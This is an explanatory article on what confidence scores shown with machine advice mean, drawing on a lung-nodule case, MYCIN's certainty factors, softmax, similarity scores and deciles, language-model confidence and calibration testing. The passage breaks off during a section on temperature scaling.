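# Confidence scores on machine advice: what they mean, how people misread them, and whether they improve decisions

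## What a confidence indicator is and what it is supposed to do

A confidence indicator is any number, word, colour or symbol shown with a machine's advice that is meant to show how likely that advice is to be correct. Chest X-ray software prints a percentage beside a suspicious shadow, and a plant-identification app prints one beside the plant's name. A language model may describe its answer as "fairly certain". A person still makes the decision, and the indicator is meant to help them judge which advice they can follow and which they should check.

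A 72-year-old man with memory trouble had a chest X-ray at the neurology clinic of a South Korean hospital. A commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, outlined a small nodule on the image and gave it an "abnormality score" of 26%. A nodule is a round spot on the lung that may be a tumour, an infection or an old scar. What does the 26% mean, and what should his doctor do about it?

The 26% most naturally means the chance that the nodule is there, but it could also mean the chance of cancer or a grade of how bad the spot looks. The literature on this product is inconsistent. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* describes the score as the probability that the image contains a malignant nodule or mass, or one of two other lung findings. *Development of a new prognostic model to predict pneumonia outcome* also calls it a probability, but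 uses it to measure how severe a patient's pneumonia looks. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, it reflects "the certainty of the AI tool".

Data from the man's hospital provide a check on these readings. In *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected*, Hwang, Shin and colleagues (2023) traced the outcomes of him and 72 other patients in whom the program had found a nodule that nobody was looking for. The nodule was real in 51 of the 73, or 70%, yet half of those real nodules had scores of about 24% or less. Read as the chance that a nodule was there, the scores were much too low. (The program had flagged 152 patients, but 79 of them lacked a follow-up image or a final diagnosis, so the true share may be below 70%.) Eight of the 73 had cancer. Scores were higher for the cancers, with a median of 85%, than for scars and other remains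 of old inflammation, with a median of 22%. The 72-year-old's nodule was in the second group.

The program counts any score above 15% as a finding, but that cut-off is a design choice. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* evaluates a competing product that gives a "confidence score" from 1 to 100 and treats only scores above 50 as positive. A 26 on that scale would count as negative. To decide whether to order a CT scan, the doctor needs to know how often nodules with such a score, in patients like this one, turn out to matter, and whether his own reading of the image and the history is a better guide than the score.

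### Basic terms

A confidence score is a confidence indicator in the form of a number. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guide for product designers, lists other forms: categories (such as high, medium and low), a list of the most likely alternatives, or a graphic with error bars. Its example of a score is "Prediction: Poison oak (80%)".

A machine's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often it is right. If it marks many pieces of advice 80% and 80% of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If fewer are correct, it is overconfident. In a tuberculosis screening programme in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, about 55% of the patients whose X-rays scored between 0.91 and 1.00 proved to have the disease, according to *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening*. Anyone who read those scores as probabilities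 of tuberculosis would have overestimated the risk by about 40 percentage points.

A confidence score can be calibrated and still not help users tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A machine that is right in 80 of 100 cases and shows 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which 20 to doubt. The score lacks discrimination, which is the ability to separate correct advice from incorrect advice, regardless of the scale used. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) call this property metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means the score does no better than chance, and 100% means it separates the two perfectly. They point out that developers can often fix calibration by rescaling the scores, but improving discrimination typically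 requires changing the model or its training.

The base rate is how common a condition is among the cases to which someone applies the system, and it affects how often a flag is correct more than most people expect. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* describes a British sample of 5,722 chest X-rays, of which radiologists had reported a suspicious nodule on roughly 1.8%. The software flagged 54.5% of these and correctly passed 83.2% of the other images. Only 5.5% of the images it flagged had such a nodule, a share called the positive predictive value. In a clinic where one image in five showed a suspicious nodule, the same two rates would give a positive predictive value of about 45%.

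Reliance is following the machine's advice. Over-reliance usually means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance case by case, because someone who accepts advice with a 95% chance of being right has decided well even if the advice turns out to be wrong. They instead define reliance as the probability that a person takes the machine's recommendation when it differs from their own, and they compare it with the same probability for a rational person who has the same information. The objection seems right, but experiments use the outcome-based definitions so often that a reader needs to know both.

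Complementarity, finally, means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. A team that beats the unaided person but not the unaided machine doesn't meet this standard. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) note in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that such a team may still be an improvement on what came before.

### The case for showing confidence

A user who knows only that a machine is right 80% of the time has no basis for trusting one piece of its advice more than another. A confidence indicator estimates how likely the machine is to be right in a particular case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, give the usual argument that, in theory, people should rely on the machine where its confidence is high and use their own judgement where it is low. Participants in their experiment saw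 the score in a sentence saying that the prediction was "correct *N times out of 10* on individuals similar to this one", which at least makes clear what the number counts.

Li and Steyvers turn the argument into an exact rule. Suppose a person has a chance *c* of being right on a case, and the machine's score on that case is *s*. Among all cases with score *s*, the machine is right with some probability P(right | *s*). The person should follow the machine when

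P(right | *s*) ≥ *c*

and otherwise go their own way. If P(right | *s*) rises with the score, there is one switch point, below which the person does better alone. For a person who can do no better than guess, the rule is to follow the machine every time, and then the indicator cannot improve accuracy at all.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but in the lung clinic a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan, so a doctor might reasonably order a CT at a 5% chance of malignancy. The same reasoning applies with a different switch point. If anything, the real probability becomes more important, because the doctor can no longer decide from a "low confidence" label alone.

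Sometimes an indicator isn't useful. Google PAIR asks designers what a user should do differently at 85.8% than at 87%. If the answer is nothing, it suggests leaving the number out.

### An example with 100 cases

The informal version of the argument leaves out one condition, which a hypothetical example shows. A machine is right in 80 of 100 cases. Its indicator marks 60 cases "high", and the machine gets 57 of them right. It marks the other 40 "low", and the machine gets 23 of them right. This is a good indicator, because the machine is right in 95% of the "high" cases and only 57.5% of the "low" ones. Anna and Ben both use it. Working alone, each is right in 70 of the 100 cases, but they get different cases wrong.

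| | Machine right | Anna right | Ben right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases marked high | 57 | 42 (70%) | 48 (80%) |
| 40 cases marked low | 23 | 28 (70%) | 22 (55%) |
| All 100, working alone | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Following the machine only on "high" | | 57 + 28 = 85 | 57 + 22 = 79 |

As expected from the argument, Anna does better than either she or the machine could alone, which is complementarity. Ben follows the same rule with the same indicator but gets 79 cases right, one fewer than if he had accepted all the advice. The difference comes entirely from the 40 doubtful cases. The machine gets 23 of these right, so a person must get more than 23 right for switching to help. Anna gets 28 and Ben gets 22. The cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for Ben, which is not unusual, since a blurred X-ray, for example, is difficult for both people and machines to read.

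"Use your own judgement when the machine is unsure" is good advice only if the user's judgement is better than the machine's in those cases. A confidence indicator contains no information about whether it is.

The example also shows why the most accurate machine may not be the most helpful. Suppose another machine is right in only 78 cases, but these include all 60 of its "high" cases and 18 of its 40 "low" ones. If Anna, who is right 70% of the time everywhere, accepts its "high" answers and decides the "low" cases herself, she now gets 60 + 28 = 88 right. Li and Steyvers derive this kind of reversal in general form, where a less accurate machine produces the better joint result because its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

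Donahue and colleagues use similar tables, with two equally common kinds of case, but measure error instead of counting correct answers. In every table, the person's average error is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. When the person relies on their own view in the kind of case where they are worse, the joint error is 0.79, higher than either alone. When they rely on it in the kind where they are better, the joint error is 0.53, still higher than the algorithm's. The joint error falls below the algorithm's, to 0.45, only when the strengths of the two differ more sharply. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a person and an algorithm will do together.

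### Where the benefit can be lost

Four steps lie between the machine and the decision. Someone has to produce the number, the number has to mean something definite, the user has to read it correctly, and the user has to combine it with their own judgment. A failure at any step can eliminate Anna's five extra correct answers.

The machine first has to produce scores that track how often it is right. If it had assigned its 60 "high" marks at random, it would be right in 80% of both groups, and Anna would get 48 + 28 = 76. She would be worse off for paying attention to the marks. Apple tells app developers that not all models produce confidence values by default, and that they should verify that the values they show correspond to the quality of the results. Outsiders can seldom check this. *Is a score enough?*, a 2025 comment on radiology software, criticises the lack of transparency about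 how these tools generate their scores, which vary between systems and within a single one.

A score may sort cases well and still have no usable meaning. Suppose the machine labels its two groups 99% and 85% instead of 95% and 57.5%, which keeps them in the same order. Anna, who knows that she is right about 70% of the time, now sees that both numbers are higher than her own, so she follows the machine in every case and gets 80% right. This may partly explain why Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured a 20% gain in accuracy from well-calibrated scores and only 2% from miscalibrated ones, in an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles.

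People can misread even an accurate confidence score. Google PAIR warns that novices may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. People also don't easily notice when a score is miscalibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 76% of participants recognised that a machine was underconfident when they had support for judging its calibration, a significantly larger share than without it. Misreading can do damage in two ways, which Guo and colleagues separate in their analysis of experiments. A person may follow the machine too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

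Ben reads everything correctly but fails at combining the information. Something similar seems to have happened in a study by Zhang and colleagues, where participants guessed people's incomes. They rightly followed the machine more when its confidence score was high, but their final answers were no more accurate, probably because they were weaker than the machine even on its low-confidence cases. Complementarity needs a source, and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work that advises researchers to identify that source concretely, for instance information that only one of the two has, rather than assume it exists because a person and a model are working together.

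Ben can't safely rely on siding with whichever of the two is surer, himself or the machine, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the weaker party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. The one exception is that it is safe to follow a party who is completely certain, because calibration then guarantees that the answer is correct.

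Siding with the more confident of two calibrated parties can give worse results than relying on either one alone. Suppose a doctor and a machine each estimate the probability of a disease for the same 35 patients. For 27 patients both give 90%, and all 27 are ill. For three patients the machine gives 90% and the doctor 40%, for another three the estimates are reversed, and none of these six is ill. For the last two both give 40%, and both patients are ill. Each party is calibrated, because 27 of its 30 patients at 90% are ill, as are two of its five at 40%. If an estimate above 50% counts as a diagnosis of disease, each is right about 30 patients alone. Siding with the more confident party gives the right answer for only 27, because that party is wrong in all six disagreements.

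## How machines produce a confidence number

The doctor and the machine in the last example both gave probabilities. Many numbers shown beside machine advice also run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 but measure something else, such as a change in belief, the similarity of two faces or a place in a ranking. How the machine computes such a number determines what a user can learn from it.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

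In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to help doctors identify the bacteria behind meningitis and blood infections and choose antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules from human specialists, and it eventually had about 500 rules. Under one rule, if a bacterium is round, stains "gram-positive" in the laboratory and grows in chains, these findings are evidence with a weight of 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. The weight is called a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how strongly evidence counts for or against a conclusion.

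Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who devised certainty factors, defined them from two probabilities. P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the evidence comes in (the prior), and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence *e*. Evidence that raises the probability has a measure of belief:

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Evidence that lowers it has a measure of disbelief:

MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h)

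For a single piece of evidence, the measure that does not apply is zero. The certainty factor is MB − MD.

The measure of belief is the share of existing doubt that the evidence removes. A certainty factor of 0.5 therefore means that the evidence removed half the doubt, so the resulting probability depends on how much doubt there was before.

| Probability before | Doubt before | Probability after evidence with a certainty factor of 0.5 |
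|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

A doctor who sees only "0.5" can't tell which row applies. The number can even rank two hypotheses in the wrong order. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) gives an example in which the same evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first gets a certainty factor of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so someone who chose the hypothesis with the higher factor would choose the less probable one. The problem would disappear if all hypotheses started out equally probable, but some diseases are more common than others.

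### How MYCIN combined its evidence

Usually more than one rule bears on a conclusion. If two rules support it with factors *x* and *y*, their combined factor is

x + y(1 − x)

The first piece of evidence removes a share *x* of the doubt, and the second removes a share *y* of what is left. David Heckerman, who studied the model at Stanford, illustrates the arithmetic in an encyclopedia article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Dr Watson telephones Sherlock Holmes to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of only 0.5. A call from Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, would support it with a factor of 0.9. Together, the two calls give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Another rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99. The program multiplies the factors along such a chain, so the factor for a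 burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

When a rule requires several findings at once, MYCIN uses the smallest of their factors. It also ignores any condition whose factor is 0.2 or less. This cut-off has no basis in the theory and was meant to spare doctors questions that could hardly change the result.

The combined factor rises quickly. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each combine to give 0.97, although none of them is strong evidence. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledge in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of their 1984 book on MYCIN, that this is a limitation for some problems, but they report that it never became serious for infectious diseases.

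Conflicting evidence did cause errors. At first the program added up all the evidence for a conclusion, added up all the evidence against it, and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine good rules in favour might give 0.999, but a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199. That is just below the cut-off, so the program would drop the conclusion altogether. From about 1977 it used a different formula for factors of opposite sign:

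(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

Under this rule, the same medical evidence gives a value above 0.99, so changing the formula alone moved a conclusion from "unknown" to near certainty.

### Why the designers avoided probabilities

Shortliffe and Buchanan had intended to use ordinary probabilities and began with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The theorem requires the prior probability of each disease and the probability of each finding given each disease. Adams says the main practical obstacle was the lack of data for estimating these probabilities. Other medical programs reduced the data they needed by assuming that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that, given the disease, the findings are independent of one another. According to Heckerman, the certainty factor was meant to avoid these assumptions, which were often false.

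The designers also objected in principle to treating the number as a probability. If 0.7 were the probability of streptococcus, the same findings would imply a 0.3 probability that it was something else, and their specialist did not accept that findings typical of streptococcus were evidence for anything else. Certainty factors avoid this because evidence that counts 0.7 for a conclusion counts −0.7 for its opposite.

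Finally, they needed numbers that busy specialists would supply. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo that discussed five alternative models and argued that the group should carefully consider one that used prior probabilities. The group never implemented it, partly because it lacked time but mostly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members preferred one number per rule to a sounder method that needed two or more.

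### The confusion with P(h|e)

When the prior is small, a certainty factor is almost the same as the probability of the conclusion. In the first row of the table above, the factor is 0.5 and the probability is 0.505. Shortliffe and Buchanan noticed this from the start and later identified it as the reason people confused the two. The similarity seemed harmless for MYCIN's main task, because each of its 120 organisms was improbable before any evidence. But MYCIN used the same scale for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5, so the certainty factor and the probability can differ substantially.

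The result depends heavily on whether the specialists who wrote the rules meant their numbers as probabilities or as certainty factors. Suppose a conclusion has a prior probability of 0.8 and the evidence raises it to 0.9. A specialist who thinks in probabilities writes 0.9. If the program treats that 0.9 as a certainty factor, it removes 90% of the remaining doubt and the probability becomes 0.98. The correct factor is 0.5, because the evidence removes only half of the remaining doubt.

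Accounts differ on whether this happened. Horvitz and Heckerman's mid-1980s paper, *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that MYCIN's specialists gave absolute beliefs, which the program then used as changes in belief. It cites a personal communication from Lawrence Fagan, who had worked on the project. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book, Buchanan and Shortliffe write that they "in effect" asked how much more strongly the specialist believed the conclusion after learning the evidence. This is their interpretation of the question, and a doctor could easily have understood it differently.

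INTERNIST-1, a program that diagnosed diseases across internal medicine, had the same problem as MYCIN. It used ratings from 0 to 5 for how strongly a finding should make a doctor consider a disease. Its creators described the rating as somewhat like P(h|e), the probability of the disease given the finding. But Horvitz and Heckerman object that the program added the ratings together as though each were a separate change in belief.

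MYCIN's numbers also reflected things other than probability. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly precise 20%, or that the rule's author was only 20% sure there was any connection. Some factors reflected how dangerous a mistake would be. *Pseudomonas* is an aggressive bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule for burned patients gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it. By 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe preferred to call certainty factors "measures of importance" and described their attempt to justify them in theory as "flawed".

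### What Adams and Heckerman found

Adams showed that much of the supposed alternative to probability was equivalent to probability theory. The formula x + y(1 − x) follows from Bayes' theorem if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among all patients and among those without the disease. He objected that such assumptions restrict the numbers in ways that nobody writing a rule would notice. For example, suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding has a measure of belief of 0.7. If a second finding is independent of the first, among all patients and among those with the disease, its measure of belief cannot exceed about 0.04, because the probability of the disease would then be above 1. MYCIN would still combine two factors of 0.7 into 0.91, which looks like an ordinary result.

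Adams found it harder to justify the multiplication used to chain one rule to the next, because no natural set of assumptions makes it correct. He thought MYCIN probably avoided problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, but he warned that the method might cause errors in other fields.

Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, started from a different fault. Under the original definition, the order in which evidence arrives changes the answer. Heckerman's example is a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4, one piece of evidence with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. Shortliffe and Buchanan had required that order make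 no difference, and their combining formulas satisfy that requirement, so the formulas are inconsistent with the definition.

Heckerman kept the formulas and replaced the definition. His version uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The odds in favour of the hypothesis after the evidence are λ times the odds before it. He then defines

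CF = (λ − 1)/λ if λ ≥ 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ < 1

Under this definition, the formulas for combining two factors follow exactly from Bayes' theorem if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

Under the new definition, a factor of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2, so it doubles the odds. A prior of 0.5 rises to 0.67 instead of 0.75, and a prior of 0.8 rises to 0.89, close to the 0.9 that the original definition gives. The difference is much larger for a prior of 0.01, which rises to only about 0.02 under the new definition but to 0.505 under the original. For MYCIN's rare organisms, a factor of 0.5 could therefore mean either an roughly even chance or a remote one, depending on which definition one accepts.

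Even the repaired version gives wrong results when pieces of evidence overlap. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands have died in the Chernobyl disaster, and each report adds to the certainty factor. If all three stories come from one telephone interview, they should count roughly once, but the formula counts them three times. Buchanan and Shortliffe knew about this danger. They had given MYCIN overlapping rules so that it could still reach a conclusion when some data were missing, and they relied on the people who wrote the rules to adjust the factors for the overlap.

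A second problem arises when one event has two possible causes. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and the radio reports an earthquake. He should now be more confident that the alarm rang but less confident that there was a burglary. MYCIN's method raises belief in the burglary too, because belief in the alarm has risen. Adding a rule that earthquakes make burglaries less likely would not fix this, because the rule would also apply on days when nobody had heard the alarm.

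Heckerman also has a practical objection to MYCIN's rules, which required doctors to judge how strongly a symptom points to a disease. Doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom, because how strongly the symptom points to the disease also depends on how common the disease is and on every other disease that causes the same symptom. Shortliffe himself later joined Heckerman in recommending an alternative, belief networks, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. These networks are diagrams that show what depends on what, and they follow the rules of probability throughout.

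### How doctors used the numbers

The MYCIN group planned to try the program on hospital wards but never did. The evidence about how doctors understood certainty factors therefore comes from those who wrote the rules. Treating physicians might have read the factors differently.

Except in rules that were true by definition, the rule writers mostly chose factors around 0.8 and 0.2. Buchanan and Shortliffe suspect that 0.8 felt less binding than 0.9, and that 0.2 was popular because it was the lowest value that would get a conclusion past the cut-off. If so, the rule writers chose numbers partly for their effect on the program.

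In 1976 the group argued about this by email. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had made his own scale, with steps of 0.05 even for very weak evidence. Bill Clancey objected that nobody had a reliable sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1, yet such small factors would decide whether a conclusion passed the cut-off. Jan Aikins worried that if the group defined the numbers precisely, doctors elsewhere might disagree with the numbers and reject MYCIN. She thought the factors should be only a common-sense guide to how valid a rule might be.

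Clancey and Greg Cooper tested in 1979 how much the exact values mattered. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in MYCIN's rules to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the treatment in one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The test was small, and the treatment could easily stay the same when the list changed, since one antibiotic often works against many organisms. Still, the result helps explain how MYCIN could give good advice with numbers whose meaning its own designers disputed. Doctors would have been well served by following the recommended treatment, but they might have been badly misled if they read the 0.7 beside an organism as its probability.

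### The softmax output of a classifier

Most image classifiers today learn from labelled examples instead of rules. For each class it knows, the network computes a raw score *z*, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class *i* the result is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K))

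where *K* is the number of classes and exp(z) is the number e (about 2.718) to the power *z*.

A plant app with three classes might give a photograph raw scores of 3 for poison oak, 1.5 for blackberry and 0.5 for maple. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 4.5 and 1.6, which total 26.2. Dividing each by the total gives 77%, 17% and 6%, and the app displays "Poison oak (77%)".

These percentages depend on how widely the raw scores are spread. Doubling the scores to 6, 3 and 1 would keep the plants in the same order but raise poison oak to 95%, while halving the original scores would lower it to 57%. The spread comes from training, which rewards the network for putting as much of the total as possible on the correct label. The average reward is highest when the percentages match the true frequencies, so training pushes the outputs towards real probabilities. But a large network can memorise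 its training pictures and then keep increasing its confidence in them. It may then be overconfident on new pictures unless its developers rescale the scores.

Softmax also compares only the classes on the list. If someone photographs a shoe, the app might compute very low raw scores for all three plants, such as −2, −5 and −6. Softmax uses only the differences between the scores, so poison oak, which scored highest, still gets 94%. That number means "poison oak rather than blackberry or maple", because the app has no class for "none of these".

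A program that looks for several findings in one image, such as a nodule and fluid in the same chest X-ray, often converts the raw score z for each finding into a separate confidence score, using 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A raw score of −1.05 becomes 26%. The confidence scores don't have to add up to 100%, because a patient can have both findings or neither.

### Similarity scores

Face-matching software has a different task, because the person in the photograph was usually not among its training examples. A network converts each face into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, and training arranges these lists so that two images of the same person come out close together. The similarity score measures how close they are. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

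similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. A vendor might display the first result as "96%", which means that the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The calculation does not measure how often pairs with that score show the same person, although many people read it that way.

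To turn the score into a decision, the developer runs the software on pairs of images whose identities are known and picks a cut-off with an acceptable rate of false matches. How much a match means depends on how many comparisons the user makes. If the false-match rate is 1 in 10,000, a passport gate that compares a traveller with one photograph will rarely produce a false match. A police search of a million photographs at the same cut-off will return about 100 false matches, each with a high similarity score.

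The same test pairs could supply a likelihood ratio like Heckerman's. If a score of 0.96 occurs 500 times as often among pairs showing the same person as among pairs showing different people, λ is 500. An investigator would still need a prior probability to turn that ratio into the chance that the suspect is the person in the photograph.

### Ranks and deciles

Some systems report how a case ranks against others. The developer computes a raw score for everyone in a reference group, sorts the group from lowest to highest and divides it into ten equal parts. A new case gets the number of the part its raw score falls in. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants, gives scores of this kind, from 1 to 10. A 7 means that the raw score is higher than those of about 60% of the reference group and lower than those of about 30%.

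A decile therefore doesn't show how common the outcome is. Suppose a bank's fraud detector places every fraudulent payment in the top tenth. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, only one in 100 payments with the maximum score of 10 is fraudulent. The same case can also get a different score if the reference group changes. A defendant who ranks in the eighth decile of a low-risk group might rank in the fifth decile of a high-risk one.

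### Three numbers from a language model

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax, just as the plant app does, but over many thousands of options. The result is the probability that the model will produce that token next. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

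P(answer) = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n

The product of the token probabilities gets smaller as the answer gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, although the longer answer isn't necessarily more doubtful. Developers often use the average per token instead, which is 0.9 for both answers.

A more basic problem is that the number measures the probability of a particular wording. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give a probability of 0.55 to starting its answer with "Canberra" and 0.35 to starting with "The" (as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra"). The 0.55 then reflects a split between two ways of phrasing the same fact rather than serious doubt about it. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem because the answer is a single letter.

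Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids the problem of phrasing. The developer asks the model the same question several times, with a setting that makes it choose tokens partly at random, and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If eight of ten answers are Canberra and two are Sydney, the confidence score for Canberra is 80%. In effect, this adds together the probabilities of all the ways of saying "Canberra". The estimate is rough, because ten answers can only give a score in steps of 10%, and it takes ten times as much computing as a single answer. The score also depends on the random setting, since more randomness usually produces more disagreement. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time, which gives the false answer a score of 100%.

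The third number, verbalised confidence, is the easiest to get. The user asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "95%" or "fairly certain". It produces this answer as it produces any other text, by choosing likely tokens one after another. It does not look up the token probabilities or count repeated answers, so the stated confidence may not agree with either. For example, a model could state 95% for an answer that it gives in only six of ten attempts. The stated confidence depends on the examples in the model's training and on how the user words the request. Developers can also train a model to state calibrated figures, but experiments are needed to show whether the training worked.

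### The numbers compared

All seven can appear on a screen as a figure between 0 and 100.

| Number | What it measures | Is it built to be a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty factor | How far evidence changes belief in a conclusion, in practice mixed with how serious an error would be | No |
| Softmax output | How strongly the network favours one class over the others on its list | Yes, but it may not match how often the network is right |
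| Similarity score | How alike two items are | No |
| Rank or decile | Where a case stands in a reference group | No |
| Token probability | How likely the model is to produce a particular piece of text | Yes, of the wording, which may be false |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How often the model gives the same answer again | It estimates the probability of repeating an answer, which may be false |
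| Verbalised confidence | What the model writes when someone asks how sure it is | Only if developers have trained it for that purpose |

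## When a score can be read as a probability

The only way to find out whether a machine's scores match how often it is right is to compare them with the true answers in cases like those people will use it for. If they don't match, the developer can often adjust the scores so that they do, and can use the same comparison to turn a score that wasn't designed as a probability into one. Any result applies only to the kind of cases tested.

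### How to test calibration

To check whether a machine is calibrated, a tester needs cases with known answers that the machine did not see in training. The tester groups these cases by score (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compares the average score in each group with the share of cases the machine got right. A reliability diagram plots these shares against the scores. The points lie on the diagonal if the machine is calibrated and below it if the machine is overconfident. When a program looks for a disease, the score usually refers to the chance that the patient has the disease, not the chance that the advice is right, so the tester compares it with the share of patients who turn out to have the disease.

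The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as the average gap between score and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here *n* is the number of cases, n_m is the number in group *m*, acc_m is the share of cases in that group that the machine got right, and conf_m is their average score.

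The machine that Anna and Ben used was right in 95% of its 60 "high" cases and 57.5% of its 40 "low" ones. If it labels the groups 99% and 85%, the gaps are 4 and 27.5 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 13.4 points.

The Brier score, another common measure, does not require grouping the cases. It is the average of (p − o)² over all cases, where *p* is the confidence score and *o* is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower values are better. For a confidence score of 99%, the squared difference is 0.0001 when the machine is right and 0.98 when it is wrong.

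The table compares three ways of labelling the same 100 answers. The discrimination figures count ties as half.

| Scores shown | Discrimination | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 57.5% | 78% | 0 | 0.126 |
| 99% and 85% | 78% | 13.4 points | 0.157 |
| 80% for every case | 50% | 0 | 0.160 |

The scores in the second row discriminate as well as those in the first but are badly calibrated, while those in the third are perfectly calibrated but do not discriminate at all. On ECE alone, the first and third rows tie. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a better single number, and it places the third row last, just behind the overconfident scores in the second. But it does not show which of the two problems a machine has, which matters because rescaling fixes only poor calibration.

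ECE has other weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and a small average can hide a large gap in a few cases. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore suggest also checking the largest gap in any group, which is 27.5 points in the second row. Opposite errors within one group can also cancel out. If the machine labelled its "high" cases 75% and its "low" cases 87.5%, the average score would be 80%, and a tester who put all 100 cases in one group would find no error.

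Narrower groups reduce this problem but contain fewer cases, so chance has more effect on the accuracy measured in each group. If a perfectly calibrated machine gives ten answers a score of 80%, it will get six or fewer of them right about one time in eight. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of groups and the number of cases in each.

### Temperature scaling

Research from 2005 found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of the larger networks of 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on small pictures in 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate but much too confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

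Their explanation is that large networks keep growing more confident about training pictures they already classify correctly. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities for those pictures got worse. They found that several design choices, such as greater depth and width, went with overconfidence, but did not claim to have proved that these choices caused it.

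The correction they recommended, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number *T* before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + ... + exp(z_K/T))

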